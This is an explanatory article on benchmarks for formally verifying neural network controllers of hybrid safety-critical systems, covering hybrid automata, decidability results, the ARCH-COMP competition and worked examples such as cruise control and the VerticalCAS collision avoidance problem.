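# Benchmarks for neural network controllers of hybrid safety-critical systems

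## What are hybrid systems, and what makes them hard to prove safe?

A hybrid system is one whose state changes both continuously, as when a ball falls, and in jumps, as when the ball hits the ground or a computer issues a new command. Most machines under computer control are hybrid. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* gives the example of a car engine in which a microprocessor regulates the flow of fuel. When such a machine can hurt people, engineers want a proof that it stays safe in every situation the design allows for, including those nobody thought to test.

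Neural networks make such proofs harder. A trained network may steer a vehicle or balance a pendulum well, but nobody can tell from reading its weights whether it is safe. Researchers therefore publish benchmarks, which are small, exactly specified control problems, each with a trained network, on which anyone can test a proof method. The best-known collection belongs to ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of the competition's category for neural network controllers, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks.

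### The hybrid automaton

The standard mathematical model is the hybrid automaton. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, in *Hybrid Automata*, introduced it as a generalisation of the timed automaton, a finite-state machine equipped with clocks. A hybrid automaton consists of:

- a finite set of modes, the discrete conditions the system can be in, such as "heater on" and "heater off";
- a finite list of real-valued variables x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as position, speed or temperature;
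- for each mode q, a flow equation x' = f_q(x), where x' stands for the rate of change of x;
- for each mode, an invariant, which is a condition that x must satisfy for as long as the system remains in that mode;
- a set of possible jumps, each leading from one mode to another or back to the same one, and each with a guard (the condition under which the jump may occur) and a reset (the change it makes to x);
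- a set of initial states, where a state is a mode together with values for all the variables.

Formulations vary slightly. Henzinger combines the guard and reset into one condition that relates the values before a jump to those after it. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), which presents an early verifier for neural controllers, keeps the two separate and adds an input u that the controller sets and a measurement y that it reads.

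A run of the automaton starts in an initial state and proceeds through a series of flows and jumps. During a flow, the mode stays the same while x follows the flow equation and always satisfies the invariant. A jump takes no time. It can happen only from a state that satisfies the guard, and it puts the system in the new mode with the values specified by the reset.

Henzinger's thermostat shows how guards and invariants differ. The temperature x falls according to x' = −0.1x when the heater is off and follows x' = 5 − 0.1x when it is on. The guard for switching on is x < 19, and the invariant of the "off" mode is x ≥ 18. So the heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees, and it must come on by the time the temperature reaches 18. If the temperature starts at 20 degrees with the heater off, it passes 19 after about 0.51 units of time and reaches 18 after about 1.05. The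 heater can switch on at any moment in between, so this one starting state has infinitely many runs, and a proof has to cover them all.

### One fall and one bounce

A bouncing ball needs only one mode. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a running example, with height p in metres and velocity v in metres per second, positive upwards. The flow equations are p' = v and v' = −9.81, and the invariant is p ≥ 0. The only jump has the guard p ≤ 0, and its reset reverses the velocity and multiplies it by a random factor between 0.85 and 0.97. The ball starts at rest, between 7 and 10 metres up.

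Take a start at exactly 7 metres. Until the ball lands,

p(t) = 7 − 4.905t² and v(t) = −9.81t.

The height reaches zero at t = √(7/4.905), or about 1.195 seconds, when the velocity is −11.72. Then v jumps instantly from −11.72 to some value between 9.96 and 11.37, while p stays at 0. The ball climbs to a height of v²/(2 × 9.81), or between 5.06 and 6.59 metres, and lands again between 2.03 and 2.32 seconds after the first bounce.

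Even this toy example can be modelled wrongly in two ways. One is that the height is still zero right after a bounce, so the guard p ≤ 0 alone would allow a second jump immediately, which would send the ball into the floor. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this in their formal definition by calculating the delay to the next jump from p and v. Adding the condition v < 0 to the guard would also work.

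The other trap is that each flight is shorter than the one before, and the durations add up to a finite number. If the factor were always 0.85, infinitely many bounces would fit into the first 14.7 seconds; with 0.97 they would fit into 78.4 seconds. A real ball comes to rest, but the model has no resting mode, and none of its runs from 7 metres gets past 78.4 seconds. Specialists call this behaviour "Zeno". Henzinger defines a nonzeno automaton as one that "cannot prevent time from diverging", and notes that only nonzeno designs can exist as real-time systems. A proof that nothing bad happens to this ball at t = 100 seconds would be correct but useless, because no run of the model reaches that time.

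### Putting a neural network in the loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled. The controller takes a measurement y from the plant and returns a command u. A neural network controller is a function, u = h(y), built up in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the ReLU, max{0, z}, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the weights no longer change, so h is a fixed and fully known function. The plant and controller, each acting on the other, form the closed loop.

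The network itself contributes no jumps here, since a ReLU network is a continuous function. They come from the computer it runs on. The controller reads the state once per control period, and its output stays constant until the next reading, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. Suppose the plant obeys one smooth equation x' = f(x, u) and the control period is T. The closed loop is then a hybrid automaton with one mode and two extra variables, the command u and a clock c:

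- flow: x' = f(x, u), u' = 0, c' = 1;
- invariant: c ≤ T;
- guard: c = T;
- reset: c becomes 0, u becomes h(x), and x stays as it is.

So the loop is hybrid even if nothing in the plant ever jumps. Analysing a smooth version, in which the network responds at every instant, can miss instability caused by holding each command until the next update. For example, let the plant be x' = u, and let the network have two ReLU neurons and compute h(x) = 3·max{0, −x} − 3·max{0, x}, which equals −3x. If the network acts continuously, x' = −3x and x shrinks towards zero from any start. Now let the same plant and network start from x = 1, with the network acting once a second. The command −3, held for a second, carries x to −2. The next command is 6, which carries x to 4, and after that x goes to −8. With a period of 0.1 seconds, each step multiplies x by 0.7, so x shrinks towards zero again.

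One of the competition's four tools, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, and Sasaki and colleagues state that its developers interpret every benchmark without the sample-and-hold. A proof from immrax therefore applies to a somewhat different closed loop from the one the other tools analyse. The difference may be slight when the control period is short, but this has to be shown.

Discrete changes can enter a closed loop in three ways. The plant may jump by itself, like the ball at the floor, the controller's clock produces a jump every period, and the controller may store a mode. VerticalCAS, a benchmark derived from an aircraft collision avoidance system, stores its previous advisory. Every second it issues one of nine advisories to the pilot, such as "do not climb". It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and the network for the actual previous advisory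 scores the nine candidates for the next one. Two aircraft in the same positions can therefore get different advice, depending on the previous advisory. The thermostat also stores a mode. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, so a function of the temperature alone could not replace the thermostat.

One system can combine these sources. An example is a ball that a player must keep in motion by choosing every tenth of a second whether to hit it. The bounces are harder to handle in a proof than the clock's jumps, which come at times known in advance and the same in every run. A bounce happens when the state crosses a boundary, so two balls released from slightly different heights bounce at different moments.

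### What there is to prove

A specification is a requirement that every run must meet, and most of the benchmarks use one of three kinds. A safety specification requires the system never to enter an unsafe state. In TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, all four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. A reach specification requires the system to get to a goal. The unicycle benchmark, a simple car model, must reach a small box of positions, headings and speeds within 10 seconds. A reach-avoid specification requires both. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid a square obstacle for 6 seconds and be in the goal region at the end.

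An instance consists of a plant, a controller, a set of initial states, a specification and a time horizon. The question of safety has a definite answer only when all five are fixed. A verdict applies only to that instance, and the example with −3x shows that a small change can reverse it.

Some safety proofs need only worst-case arithmetic. Henzinger describes a railway gate that must be fully closed whenever the train is within 10 metres. The train signals its approach at 1,000 metres and never exceeds 50 metres per second. The controller orders the gate down within u seconds of the signal, and an open gate takes 10 seconds to close. Since the train needs at least 990/50 = 19.8 seconds to come within 10 metres, every reaction delay u below 9.8 seconds is safe. This holds however the train's speed varies within the limit, and the proof requires no simulation.

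When a neural network chooses the commands, the worst case is harder to spot. The general method is to examine the reachable set, the set of all states that the closed loop can enter from the given initial states. The system is safe exactly when this set contains no unsafe state. Computing the set exactly is rarely possible, so verification tools use an over-approximation, a set that is easier to handle and contains every reachable state, possibly along with others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set, so the system is safe.

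A set that encloses all reachable states can overlap the unsafe states even when the system is safe. Suppose the ball from the earlier example starts anywhere between 7 and 10 metres. After 1.3 seconds, balls from the higher starts have not yet bounced and are falling at 12.75 metres per second, while those from lower starts have bounced and are rising at between 8.9 and 12.4 metres per second. The smallest rectangle around all these states stretches from −12.75 to 12.4 in velocity and from 0 to 1.7 in height, so it includes a motionless ball one metre above the floor, although no run produces one. A specification requiring a speed of at least 5 metres per second at that moment would hold in every run, yet the rectangle would overlap the unsafe states. The overlap shows only that the rectangle is too coarse. Jumps often cause this because they split a connected set of states into pieces that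 lie far apart.

To prove a system unsafe, then, a tool needs an actual run that violates the specification. An ordinary simulation only approximates a run, because it carries numerical error. The developers of CORA, another of the competing tools, therefore simulate random runs first, and when one appears to violate the specification, they check it with reachability analysis. Here an over-approximation can establish a violation. It stays thin because it starts from one point, and if all of it lies among the unsafe states at some instant, so does the true state. A partial overlap would still prove nothing.

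This leaves three possible verdicts. "Verified" means that the tool has proved the specification for the whole instance, "falsified" means that it has shown a violation, and "unknown" means that it has done neither. An unknown verdict is evidence of neither safety nor danger. On the spacecraft docking benchmark, for example, CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its computed set grew out of control, and the verdict was unknown.

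### Why "unknown" will not go away

A better tool could turn many of these unknowns into answers, but no tool could do so for all hybrid automata. The obstacle is the reachability problem, which is to determine whether any run of a given automaton reaches a given target. Alur and colleagues had noted that this problem is undecidable even for very restricted classes of automata, so no algorithm can always stop with the right answer. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) set out to find the boundary between the decidable and undecidable classes.

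They placed initialized rectangular automata on the decidable side. "Rectangular" means that each variable has its own range of possible rates and that no variable affects another. For example, the water level in a tank might fall at 2 to 4 centimetres per second with a valve in one position and rise at 1 to 3 with the valve in the other. "Initialized" means that whenever a jump changes a variable's range of rates, it also replaces that variable's value. For this class, they gave an algorithm that always terminates and whose memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. Timed automata, in which every variable is a clock running at rate 1, are a special case.

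Adding a single stopwatch to a timed automaton is enough to lose decidability. A stopwatch is a variable that the automaton can stop and restart without losing its value. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the full proof, which uses such an automaton to simulate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer with two whole-number counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. No algorithm can tell for every two-counter machine whether it will ever halt.

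The trick is to store a counter in a clock. The number n becomes the clock value 2^(1−n), so 0, 1, 2 and 3 turn into 2, 1, ½ and ¼. All clocks return to zero on reaching 4, which means that each is back at its old value after a round of 4 time units. Lowering the counter by one now amounts to doubling the clock value, and the stopwatch can do that:

1. At the start of a round, the clock shows some value x, and the stopwatch holds a copy of x.
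2. The stopwatch stands still until the clock reaches 4. This takes 4 − x units of time.
3. The stopwatch runs for the rest of the round, which lasts another x units. It now shows 2x.
4. The automaton copies that value back to the clock.

To increment the counter, the automaton must halve x. It guesses a number, doubles the guess by the same steps, checks that the result equals x, and keeps the guess. It can simulate every instruction of the machine in this way, and it can reach a certain mode exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Keeping the physical quantities within bounds does not help, because the clock values already stay between 0 and 4 and the automaton stores its unlimited memory in ever finer fractions.

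The thermostat and the ball both lie outside the decidable class, because the temperature affects its own rate of change and the ball's velocity v determines how its position p changes. Plants whose equations contain sines and products of variables also lie outside it. Many of the simpler undecidable classes still have a procedure that works forward from the initial states, one flow or jump at a time. It stops if it reaches the target or if the set of states it has found stops growing. Otherwise it runs for ever, and an observer cannot tell whether it will stop at the next step. A tool that has to stop at some point, and must never give a wrong proof, therefore needs to be able to answer "unknown" as well as "safe" or "unsafe".

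The theorem does not explain every unknown in a results table, because this form of undecidability concerns runs of any length, while a competition instance lasts a few seconds and a limited number of control periods. Within such a horizon, the difficulty is more often exact arithmetic. Ivanov and colleagues studied networks that use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), instead of the ReLU, and asked whether the output can land in a given set when the input comes from another. With one hidden layer, the question is decidable under mild assumptions. With more layers, their proof of decidability assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, even though the question leaves out the plant. They add that the question becomes decidable for deep networks too if every constraint may be relaxed by some small amount δ. Verification tools use a similar relaxation when they round their sets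 outwards. They can still prove an instance safe if the margin is wide, but may return unknown for a narrowly safe instance until someone uses more computing time to calculate tighter sets.

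## How is a physical system turned into a benchmark for a neural controller?

To turn a real machine into a benchmark for a neural controller, an author has to settle:

- the equations of the plant;
- the trained network, with any scaling of its inputs and outputs;
- the control period;
- the set of initial states;
- the disturbances, which are influences on the plant that the controller does not command, such as a gust of wind or another driver's braking;
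- the specification;
- the time horizon.

These choices describe the five parts of an instance in more detail: the control period is part of the controller, for example, and the disturbances are part of the plant. Some choices only make a proof longer, while others determine whether there is anything difficult to prove, as the competition's cruise control benchmark shows.

### A cruise control instance, worked through

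A car with adaptive cruise control, called the ego car, follows a lead car. It tries to hold a set speed of 30 while keeping a safe distance. Each car has a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, so the plant has six state variables. Sasaki and colleagues use the same three equations for both cars:

x' = v, v' = a, a' = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

Here c is the commanded acceleration, and the last term stands for air drag. The unit of length is not stated, but metres fit the numbers. The third equation delays the car's response. Ignoring drag, if c jumps from zero to a new value, the car reaches 63 per cent of that acceleration after half a second and 98 per cent after two seconds. The model does not include gears, hills or wet roads.

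The network has five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap to the lead car, the ego car's velocity, the distance between the cars and their relative velocity, and its output is the ego car's command c. The first two inputs are constants here, so only three vary, and neither car's acceleration is an input. If every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, the network has 1,821 weights and offsets. That is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, but no controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons. In the first round, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, supplied four networks for this plant, with 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers. Each made a separate instance, and only the five-layer one is still in use.

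Sasaki and colleagues list no scaling for the cruise control network, but several other networks need it. For TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, the user has to subtract 10 from one network's output and multiply the outputs of the other two by 11 to get the command. A developer who forgot the subtraction would analyse a cart with a constant extra push of 10 on its weight instead of the intended system. The spacecraft docking benchmark removes this risk by building the scaling into the network as additional layers.

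With a control period of 0.1 seconds and a horizon of 5 seconds, the network issues 50 commands, and the ego car travels about 3 metres between commands. The spacecraft gets 40 commands in 40 seconds. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds and issues 500 commands. The number of commands matters because a verification tool has to propagate its sets through the network once per command, and any over-approximation it adds can grow from step to step.

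At the start, the two cars may be anywhere within these ranges:

| | Position | Velocity | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 90 to 110 | 32 to 32.2 | 0 |
| Ego car | 10 to 11 | 30 to 30.2 | 0 |

The lead car then brakes with a constant command of −2. For the next 5 seconds, the specification requires a gap between the cars of at least 10 + 1.4v, where v is the ego car's velocity and 1.4 seconds is the desired time gap. This is much stricter than checking for a collision, which is how Sasaki and colleagues describe the aim. At a speed of 30, any gap below 52 metres is a failure.

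The table gives the situation at time zero:

- the gap lies between 90 − 11 = 79 and 110 − 10 = 100;
- the required gap lies between 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 and 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28.

The smallest starting margin is therefore 79 − 52.28 = 26.72 metres, which occurs when the lead car starts as far back as possible and the ego car starts as far forward and as fast as possible.

Whether that is a lot depends on what can happen in 5 seconds. Suppose the network did nothing at all and always returned c = 0. Ignoring drag, the ego car would keep its speed of 30.2 and cover 151 metres. The lead car, starting at 32 and braking, would cover

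32t − t² + t − ½(1 − e^(−2t)),

which is 139.5 metres at t = 5. The gap would shrink from 79 to 67.5 metres, still 15.2 more than required. Even a network that held its command at +0.9, speeding up behind a braking car, would just satisfy the specification.

This instance is therefore easy for the controller, in large part because the horizon is only 5 seconds. If the ego car did not react, the gap would become too small after about 6.7 seconds, and the cars would collide after about 10.4. A do-nothing controller would therefore be unsafe over a 7-second horizon. The disturbance, which is the lead car's command, matters just as much. It is fixed at −2, and at −4 the do-nothing controller would fail within the original 5 seconds. A proof for this instance covers 50 commands from a single network, with a lead car that brakes in one particular way.

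This benchmark is a more serious test because the tool computes a range for the gap and a range for the required gap, and the two must not overlap at any point in the 5 seconds. The wide margin allows the computed ranges to be somewhat wider than necessary, which may be why all four tools verified the benchmark in 2026.

Other benchmarks specify only which values the disturbance may take. In the unicycle model, an unknown error w of at most 0.0001 is added to the car's acceleration. The description does not specify whether w may change during a run. JuliaReach's developers treat it as a constant of unknown value, so their proof covers every constant error but not errors that fluctuate. In VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system, the disturbance is the pilot, who may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. Developers whose tools cannot efficiently follow every possible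 sequence of choices may limit their proof to a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, or to one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

Time can also be modelled as either continuous or a series of steps. The competition's equations use continuous time, but a tool may also work with a version in which each step of length Δt changes the state from x to x + f(x)Δt. For cruise control with steps of 0.1 seconds, this formula would move the acceleration 20 per cent of the way to the commanded value in each step, while the continuous equations move it 18.1 per cent in the same time. Because of this difference, each version needs its own proof.

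### Where the controllers come from

Most of the networks whose training Sasaki and colleagues describe learned by imitation. A common method to imitate is model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to compute the best sequence of commands for the near future, carries out the first one, and then repeats the calculation from the new state. The unicycle network was trained this way, and TORA's first network and the cruise control network also derive from this method. The attitude control network, which turns a rigid body such as a satellite, learned from a known nonlinear controller. For the two pendulums and the airplane, the developers used behaviour cloning, in which a network learns from recorded pairs of states and commands to give the same commands.

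A network trained to imitate a model predictive controller does not inherit that controller's guarantees. The controller can check a limit explicitly each time it plans, whereas the network only produces similar commands. Small errors can also take the plant into states missing from the training examples, where the network's commands may be even worse. A violation may therefore mean that the original controller was unsafe or that the network imitated it poorly, and the verdict alone does not show which.

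Some of these copies fail. All three tools that tried the airplane benchmark in 2026 found a violation. Failing instances are useful in a test collection because, without them, a faulty tool that declared everything safe would get a perfect score.

In reinforcement learning, a network learns without a teacher by trying out commands, usually in simulation, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. The docking controller was trained this way, with two changes to the published procedure. Its only inputs were the spacecraft's position and velocity, and a smooth function replaced the abrupt cut-off that had limited its commands. A high reward shows that the controller did well in its training runs, but the specification also covers rare runs that hardly affect the average reward.

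The navigation benchmark compares two ways of training a controller. It has two networks of the same shape for the same robot, obstacle and goal. The developers trained the first by ordinary reinforcement learning, one state at a time. For the second, they represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusted the weights based on the network's outputs for the whole set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and just over 2 seconds to verify the second. A short computing time can therefore be due as much to the network's training as to the tool.

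### From single case studies to a yearly competition

The demand for shared test problems is older than neural controllers. In *Benchmarks for hybrid systems verification*, Fehnker and Ivančić (2004) complained that most published examples were small ones researchers had devised to illustrate their own methods. The rest were industrial case studies, which took expert knowledge to model and gave a single result that was hard to compare with others. Fehnker and Ivančić proposed three simple problems that users could enlarge at will and extend with features known to cause trouble for verification tools.

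A larger suite for reachability analysis followed in 2015. RWTH Aachen's *Benchmarks of continuous and hybrid systems* sorts its models by the type of their equations and lists the size of each. The bouncing ball is one of the smallest, while a system of two tanks with a controller has 22 variables, 34 modes and 296 jumps. Most of the models come with a file for the tool Flow*, and the linear ones also have a file for another tool, SpaceEx.

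These models have a fixed size, more or less. In the same year, Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmark*, presented a program that generates new instances on request. The plant is a network of tanks joined by channels, and the level in each tank changes at the rate of inflow minus outflow. The controller works through a series of phases, opening or closing channels in each. A phase can contain several options, which act on the same channels but set different flow rates. The user can make the discrete part harder by adding phases and options, and can separately choose how a channel opens:

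- the flow takes on a value within a given range immediately;
- the flow changes at a constant rate;
- the flow approaches its target quickly at first and then more slowly.

If a tool handles the first kind but fails on the third, with the same tanks and phases, its developers know that the continuous dynamics caused the failure.

Bak and colleagues published the generator in the joint proceedings of the first two workshops on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH), held in 2014 and 2015. The workshop collects benchmark proposals, and the list on the research portal CPS-VO, *Benchmarks 2020*, includes ground collision avoidance for the F-16 fighter, lane changes by autonomous cars and the detection of collisions with space debris.

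The workshop's competition added a category for neural network controllers in 2019. Three tools took part (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig), and there were five problems: cruise control, TORA, the unicycle, a cart-pole and an abstract system with three variables. Not every tool could attempt every problem. For example, the unicycle has two commands, and the version of NNV in the competition allowed only one.

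By 2023 there were ten problems, and since 2024 there have been twelve. Five tools competed in 2024 and again in 2025, and four in 2026, when NNV no longer took part. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, call the 2024 round the eighth in the abstract and the sixth in the introduction. Counting from 2019, it was the sixth, and the eighth took place in 2026.

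A benchmark can keep its name while the problem changes. In 2019, TORA's state variables had to stay between −1 and 1, but the limits are now −2 and 2. The single pendulum's maximum starting angle was 1.2 radians in 2023 and is 1.175 in 2026. The organisers altered three specifications in 2024. If a tool fails on a benchmark one year and succeeds in a later one, the instance may have changed, which is the first thing to check. The twelve problems have stayed the same since 2024, so comparisons between the latest rounds are much more reliable.

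### Formats and repeatability

A fair comparison requires giving every tool the same problem, which is difficult because the tools read different file formats. The competition provides the plants in a plain form, such as MATLAB functions, from which participants copy the equations. The networks come in up to three formats: ONNX (a common exchange format for neural networks), a MATLAB data file, and the format the benchmark's proposer used. Two of the TORA networks have no ONNX version. The specifications are in a plain text file.

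Written benchmark descriptions can contain errors, as the competition's own do. Sasaki and colleagues list VerticalCAS advisories such as "climb" with a minimum rate of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second, so the intended unit is almost certainly feet per minute (1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second). The unit affects the model because the pilot may stop accelerating once the aircraft complies with a repeated advisory, and the aircraft would never comply with a minimum of 1,500 feet per second. In the attitude control description, the stated aim is to show that the specification does not hold, but three tools proved that it does.

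A common machine-readable format would prevent some of these misunderstandings. VNN-COMP, a separate competition for isolated neural networks, already has one, VNN-LIB, which it uses alongside ONNX. Its task is simpler, since a question about an isolated network needs only a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A closed loop also needs the plant, the connection between plant and controller, the control period and the horizon. Sasaki and colleagues suggest either a counterpart to VNN-LIB or a single file that holds all of this, and hope this would help new tools join. As of 2026, neither is a standard in the closed-loop competition.

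Automatic translation is the other remedy, but it can make model files much larger. Bak and colleagues' tank generator produces models for SpaceEx, which accepts a system as several communicating automata. The other tools needed one large automaton, so a program called Hyst merged the parts. For a network of four tanks, the file grew from 29 to 445 kilobytes. The team checked the merged model by translating it back and confirming that SpaceEx computed the same reachable set as before.

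Even a correct translation was not always usable. Flow* could not handle mode names longer than 100 characters, so the team had to change Flow*'s source code. A worse problem came from cycles of modes in which the system spends no time. Tools that did not detect states they had already explored kept jumping around these cycles without time advancing. This is the same Zeno behaviour as in the bouncing ball, but here it was caused by the way the model was written.

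A fair comparison requires a shared problem and results that others can reproduce. In 2019, the developers ran their tools on their own computers, so the published times depended on the computers as well as the methods. Johnson (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, then checked the results independently, scoring the submitted packages on criteria such as how much of the published material they could regenerate and how well they explained the steps to another researcher.

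The present system dates from 2023, when all tools ran on the same hardware for the first time (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, 2023). Developers submit a Docker image, a package that contains the tool and the software it depends on. A server runs the image automatically and returns the results at once. In 2026 the server had a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. With the problems and hardware unchanged from the year before, a change in computing time can be attributed to the software. JuliaReach's time for one TORA instance fell from 232 to 66 seconds after its developers rewrote part of its code.

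The times are still a rough guide for comparing different tools, because the tools are written in different programming languages and their developers adjust settings such as error tolerances to each benchmark by hand. The organisers do not rank the tools.

A rerun also can't show that a tool solved a different problem from the others, because the server runs whatever model is in the package, including immrax's version without the sample-and-hold. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) found in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that this difference led to conflicting results on two of the twelve benchmarks, the single pendulum and attitude control.

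## How much switching between modes do the benchmarks contain?

The 2026 competition problems contain very little switching. In eleven of the twelve, the plant follows one set of smooth equations throughout, and the only jumps occur at the ticks of the controller's clock. Only VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance problem, stores a discrete mode.

In the table, the plant variables exclude the clock and the held command, and network size means hidden layers × neurons per layer.

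| Problem | Plant variables | Network size | Control period | Specification | Source of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | not stated | 0.05 s | angle within limits from 0.5 to 1 s | clock |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | nine networks, 5 × 20 | 1 s | avoid a height band for 10 s | clock and stored advisory |
| TORA | 4 | 3 layers, width not stated; two of 3 × 20 | 1 s; 0.5 s | stay in a box for 20 s; reach a set within 5 s | clock |
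| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 0.2 s | reach a box within 10 s | clock |
| Double pendulum | 4 | not stated (two networks) | 0.05 s; 0.02 s | stay in a box for 1 s; for 0.4 s | clock |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 1 s | obey a distance-dependent speed limit for 40 s | clock |
| Navigation | 4 | two networks, 2 × 64 | 0.2 s | avoid an obstacle, be at the goal after 6 s | clock |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 0.02 s | be balanced and centred from 8 to 10 s | clock |
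| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 0.1 s | keep a safe gap for 5 s | clock |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | avoid a box for 3 s | clock |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | reach an altitude range and stay there, within 5 s | clock |
| Airplane | 12 | not stated | 0.1 s | stay within limits for 2 s | clock |

Sasaki and colleagues do not sort their problems by the source of the jumps, so the last column is based on the equations they print. They describe the task in general as x' = f(x, u), where a single function f governs the plant at all times. Ivanov and colleagues' Verisig is more general because it allows plants to have their own modes.

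The clock's jumps happen at the same times in every run, so a tool can treat the closed loop as a series of smooth problems, one per control period. immrax leaves out the sample-and-hold, so its six reported instances contain no jumps.

### Machines that jump, modelled without jumps

Some of these machines switch modes in reality, but their models leave the switches out. CartPole's cart moves on a rail and its position lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the equations contain no end stops, so a simulated cart that reached the end would keep moving. The quadrotor starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4, and its model has no ground. In the cruise control model, the braking lead car would start to reverse after about 16 seconds because there is no mode for standing still.

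The docking problem ends after 40 seconds, long before the spacecraft reaches its target. The spacecraft starts at least 99 metres away, if the unstated unit is the metre. The specification limits its speed to about half a metre per second at most, so a spacecraft that obeys it covers about 20 metres in that time.

A benchmark can omit a jump without changing the result if no run reaches the jump's guard, and a proof can establish this. For CartPole, the positions CORA computes stay well inside the rail for the starting states it covers, so adding end stops would not change the result. The 5-second cruise control horizon ends before the lead car could stop. These simplifications are legitimate, but they leave out landing, docking and hitting a stop, when such machines are hardest to analyse.

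### How VerticalCAS works

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) created VerticalCAS in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* as an example based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They first computed a score for each advisory in each situation on a grid, then trained networks to approximate the scores. The scores penalise near collisions, needless alerts, and advice that reverses or strengthens earlier advice. Because the scores depend on earlier advice, the system stores its previous advisory and has a separate network for each of the nine possible previous advisories.

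Three numbers describe the encounter between the pilot's own aircraft and the other one, called the intruder:

- h, the intruder's altitude minus the pilot's own, in feet;
- v, the own aircraft's climb rate, which is negative in a descent;
- τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally.

The network for the previous advisory takes h, v and τ as inputs, and the advisory it scores highest becomes the new one. In hybrid automata terms, the nine advisories are modes. The guard for a jump from one advisory to another is the set of states in which the first advisory's network gives the second the highest score. These guards are implicit in the networks' weights, so a verification tool has to work them out.

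The pilot then chooses an acceleration a. With g = 32.2 feet per second squared, the competition permits these values:

- after "clear of conflict", −g/8, 0 or g/8;
- after "do not descend" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute", g/4, 7g/24 or g/3;
- after "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute", the same three values downwards;
- after any of the four advisories that strengthen a climb or descent, to 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute, only g/3 in the required direction.

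If an advisory other than "clear of conflict" repeats the previous one and the aircraft already complies, the acceleration is zero. Julian and Kochenderfer had let the pilot choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, so the competition's three values are a simplification.

After one second, the new values are

h − v − a/2, v + a and τ − 1.

Climbing reduces h because h measures the intruder's altitude from the pilot's own.

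Julian and Kochenderfer's paper confirms that the competition's minimum climb rates should be in feet per minute. The competition's description appears to contain a second error. It prints τ + 1 instead of τ − 1, although the accompanying text describes τ as decreasing. τ is an input to the networks, so a developer who copied the printed equation would query them about an intruder that was getting further away, and they might give different advice. CORA's plots show τ decreasing, as in the original.

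### Three seconds of an encounter

In the competition's instance, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the own aircraft, which is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. τ is 25 and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". At every whole second for the next ten seconds, the two altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet.

Take h = −131 and v = −22.5, and assume that the system issues an advisory permitting g/4 to g/3 upwards throughout. If the pilot always chooses the weakest response, a = g/4 = 8.05:

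- after 1 second, h = −131 + 22.5 − 4.025 = −112.525 and v = −14.45;
- after 2 seconds, h = −112.525 + 14.45 − 4.025 = −102.1 and v = −6.4;
- after 3 seconds, h = −102.1 + 6.4 − 4.025 = −99.725.

The aircraft has entered the forbidden band by about three inches. In another case, it starts two feet closer to the intruder, at h = −129, but the pilot chooses the middle value, 7g/24 (about 9.39). The altitude difference is −111.2, −102.8 and −103.8 feet after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The descent has turned into a climb, and the aircraft stays outside the band.

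An aircraft that descends at speed s and accelerates upwards at a constant rate a loses s²/(2a) feet of altitude before it levels off. For the closest start, where the aircraft are 129 feet apart in altitude, the table lists the smallest resulting altitude difference next to the competition's verdicts. The "worst" acceleration, which brings the aircraft closer together, is g/4 under the assumption above.

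| Initial descent (ft/s) | Smallest difference with g/4 (ft) | Verdict, worst acceleration | Smallest difference with 7g/24 (ft) | Verdict, middle acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 105.4 | verified | 108.8 | verified |
| 22.5 | 97.6 | falsified | 102.0 | verified |
| 25.5 | 88.6 | falsified | 94.4 | falsified |
| 28.5 | 78.5 | falsified | 85.8 | falsified |

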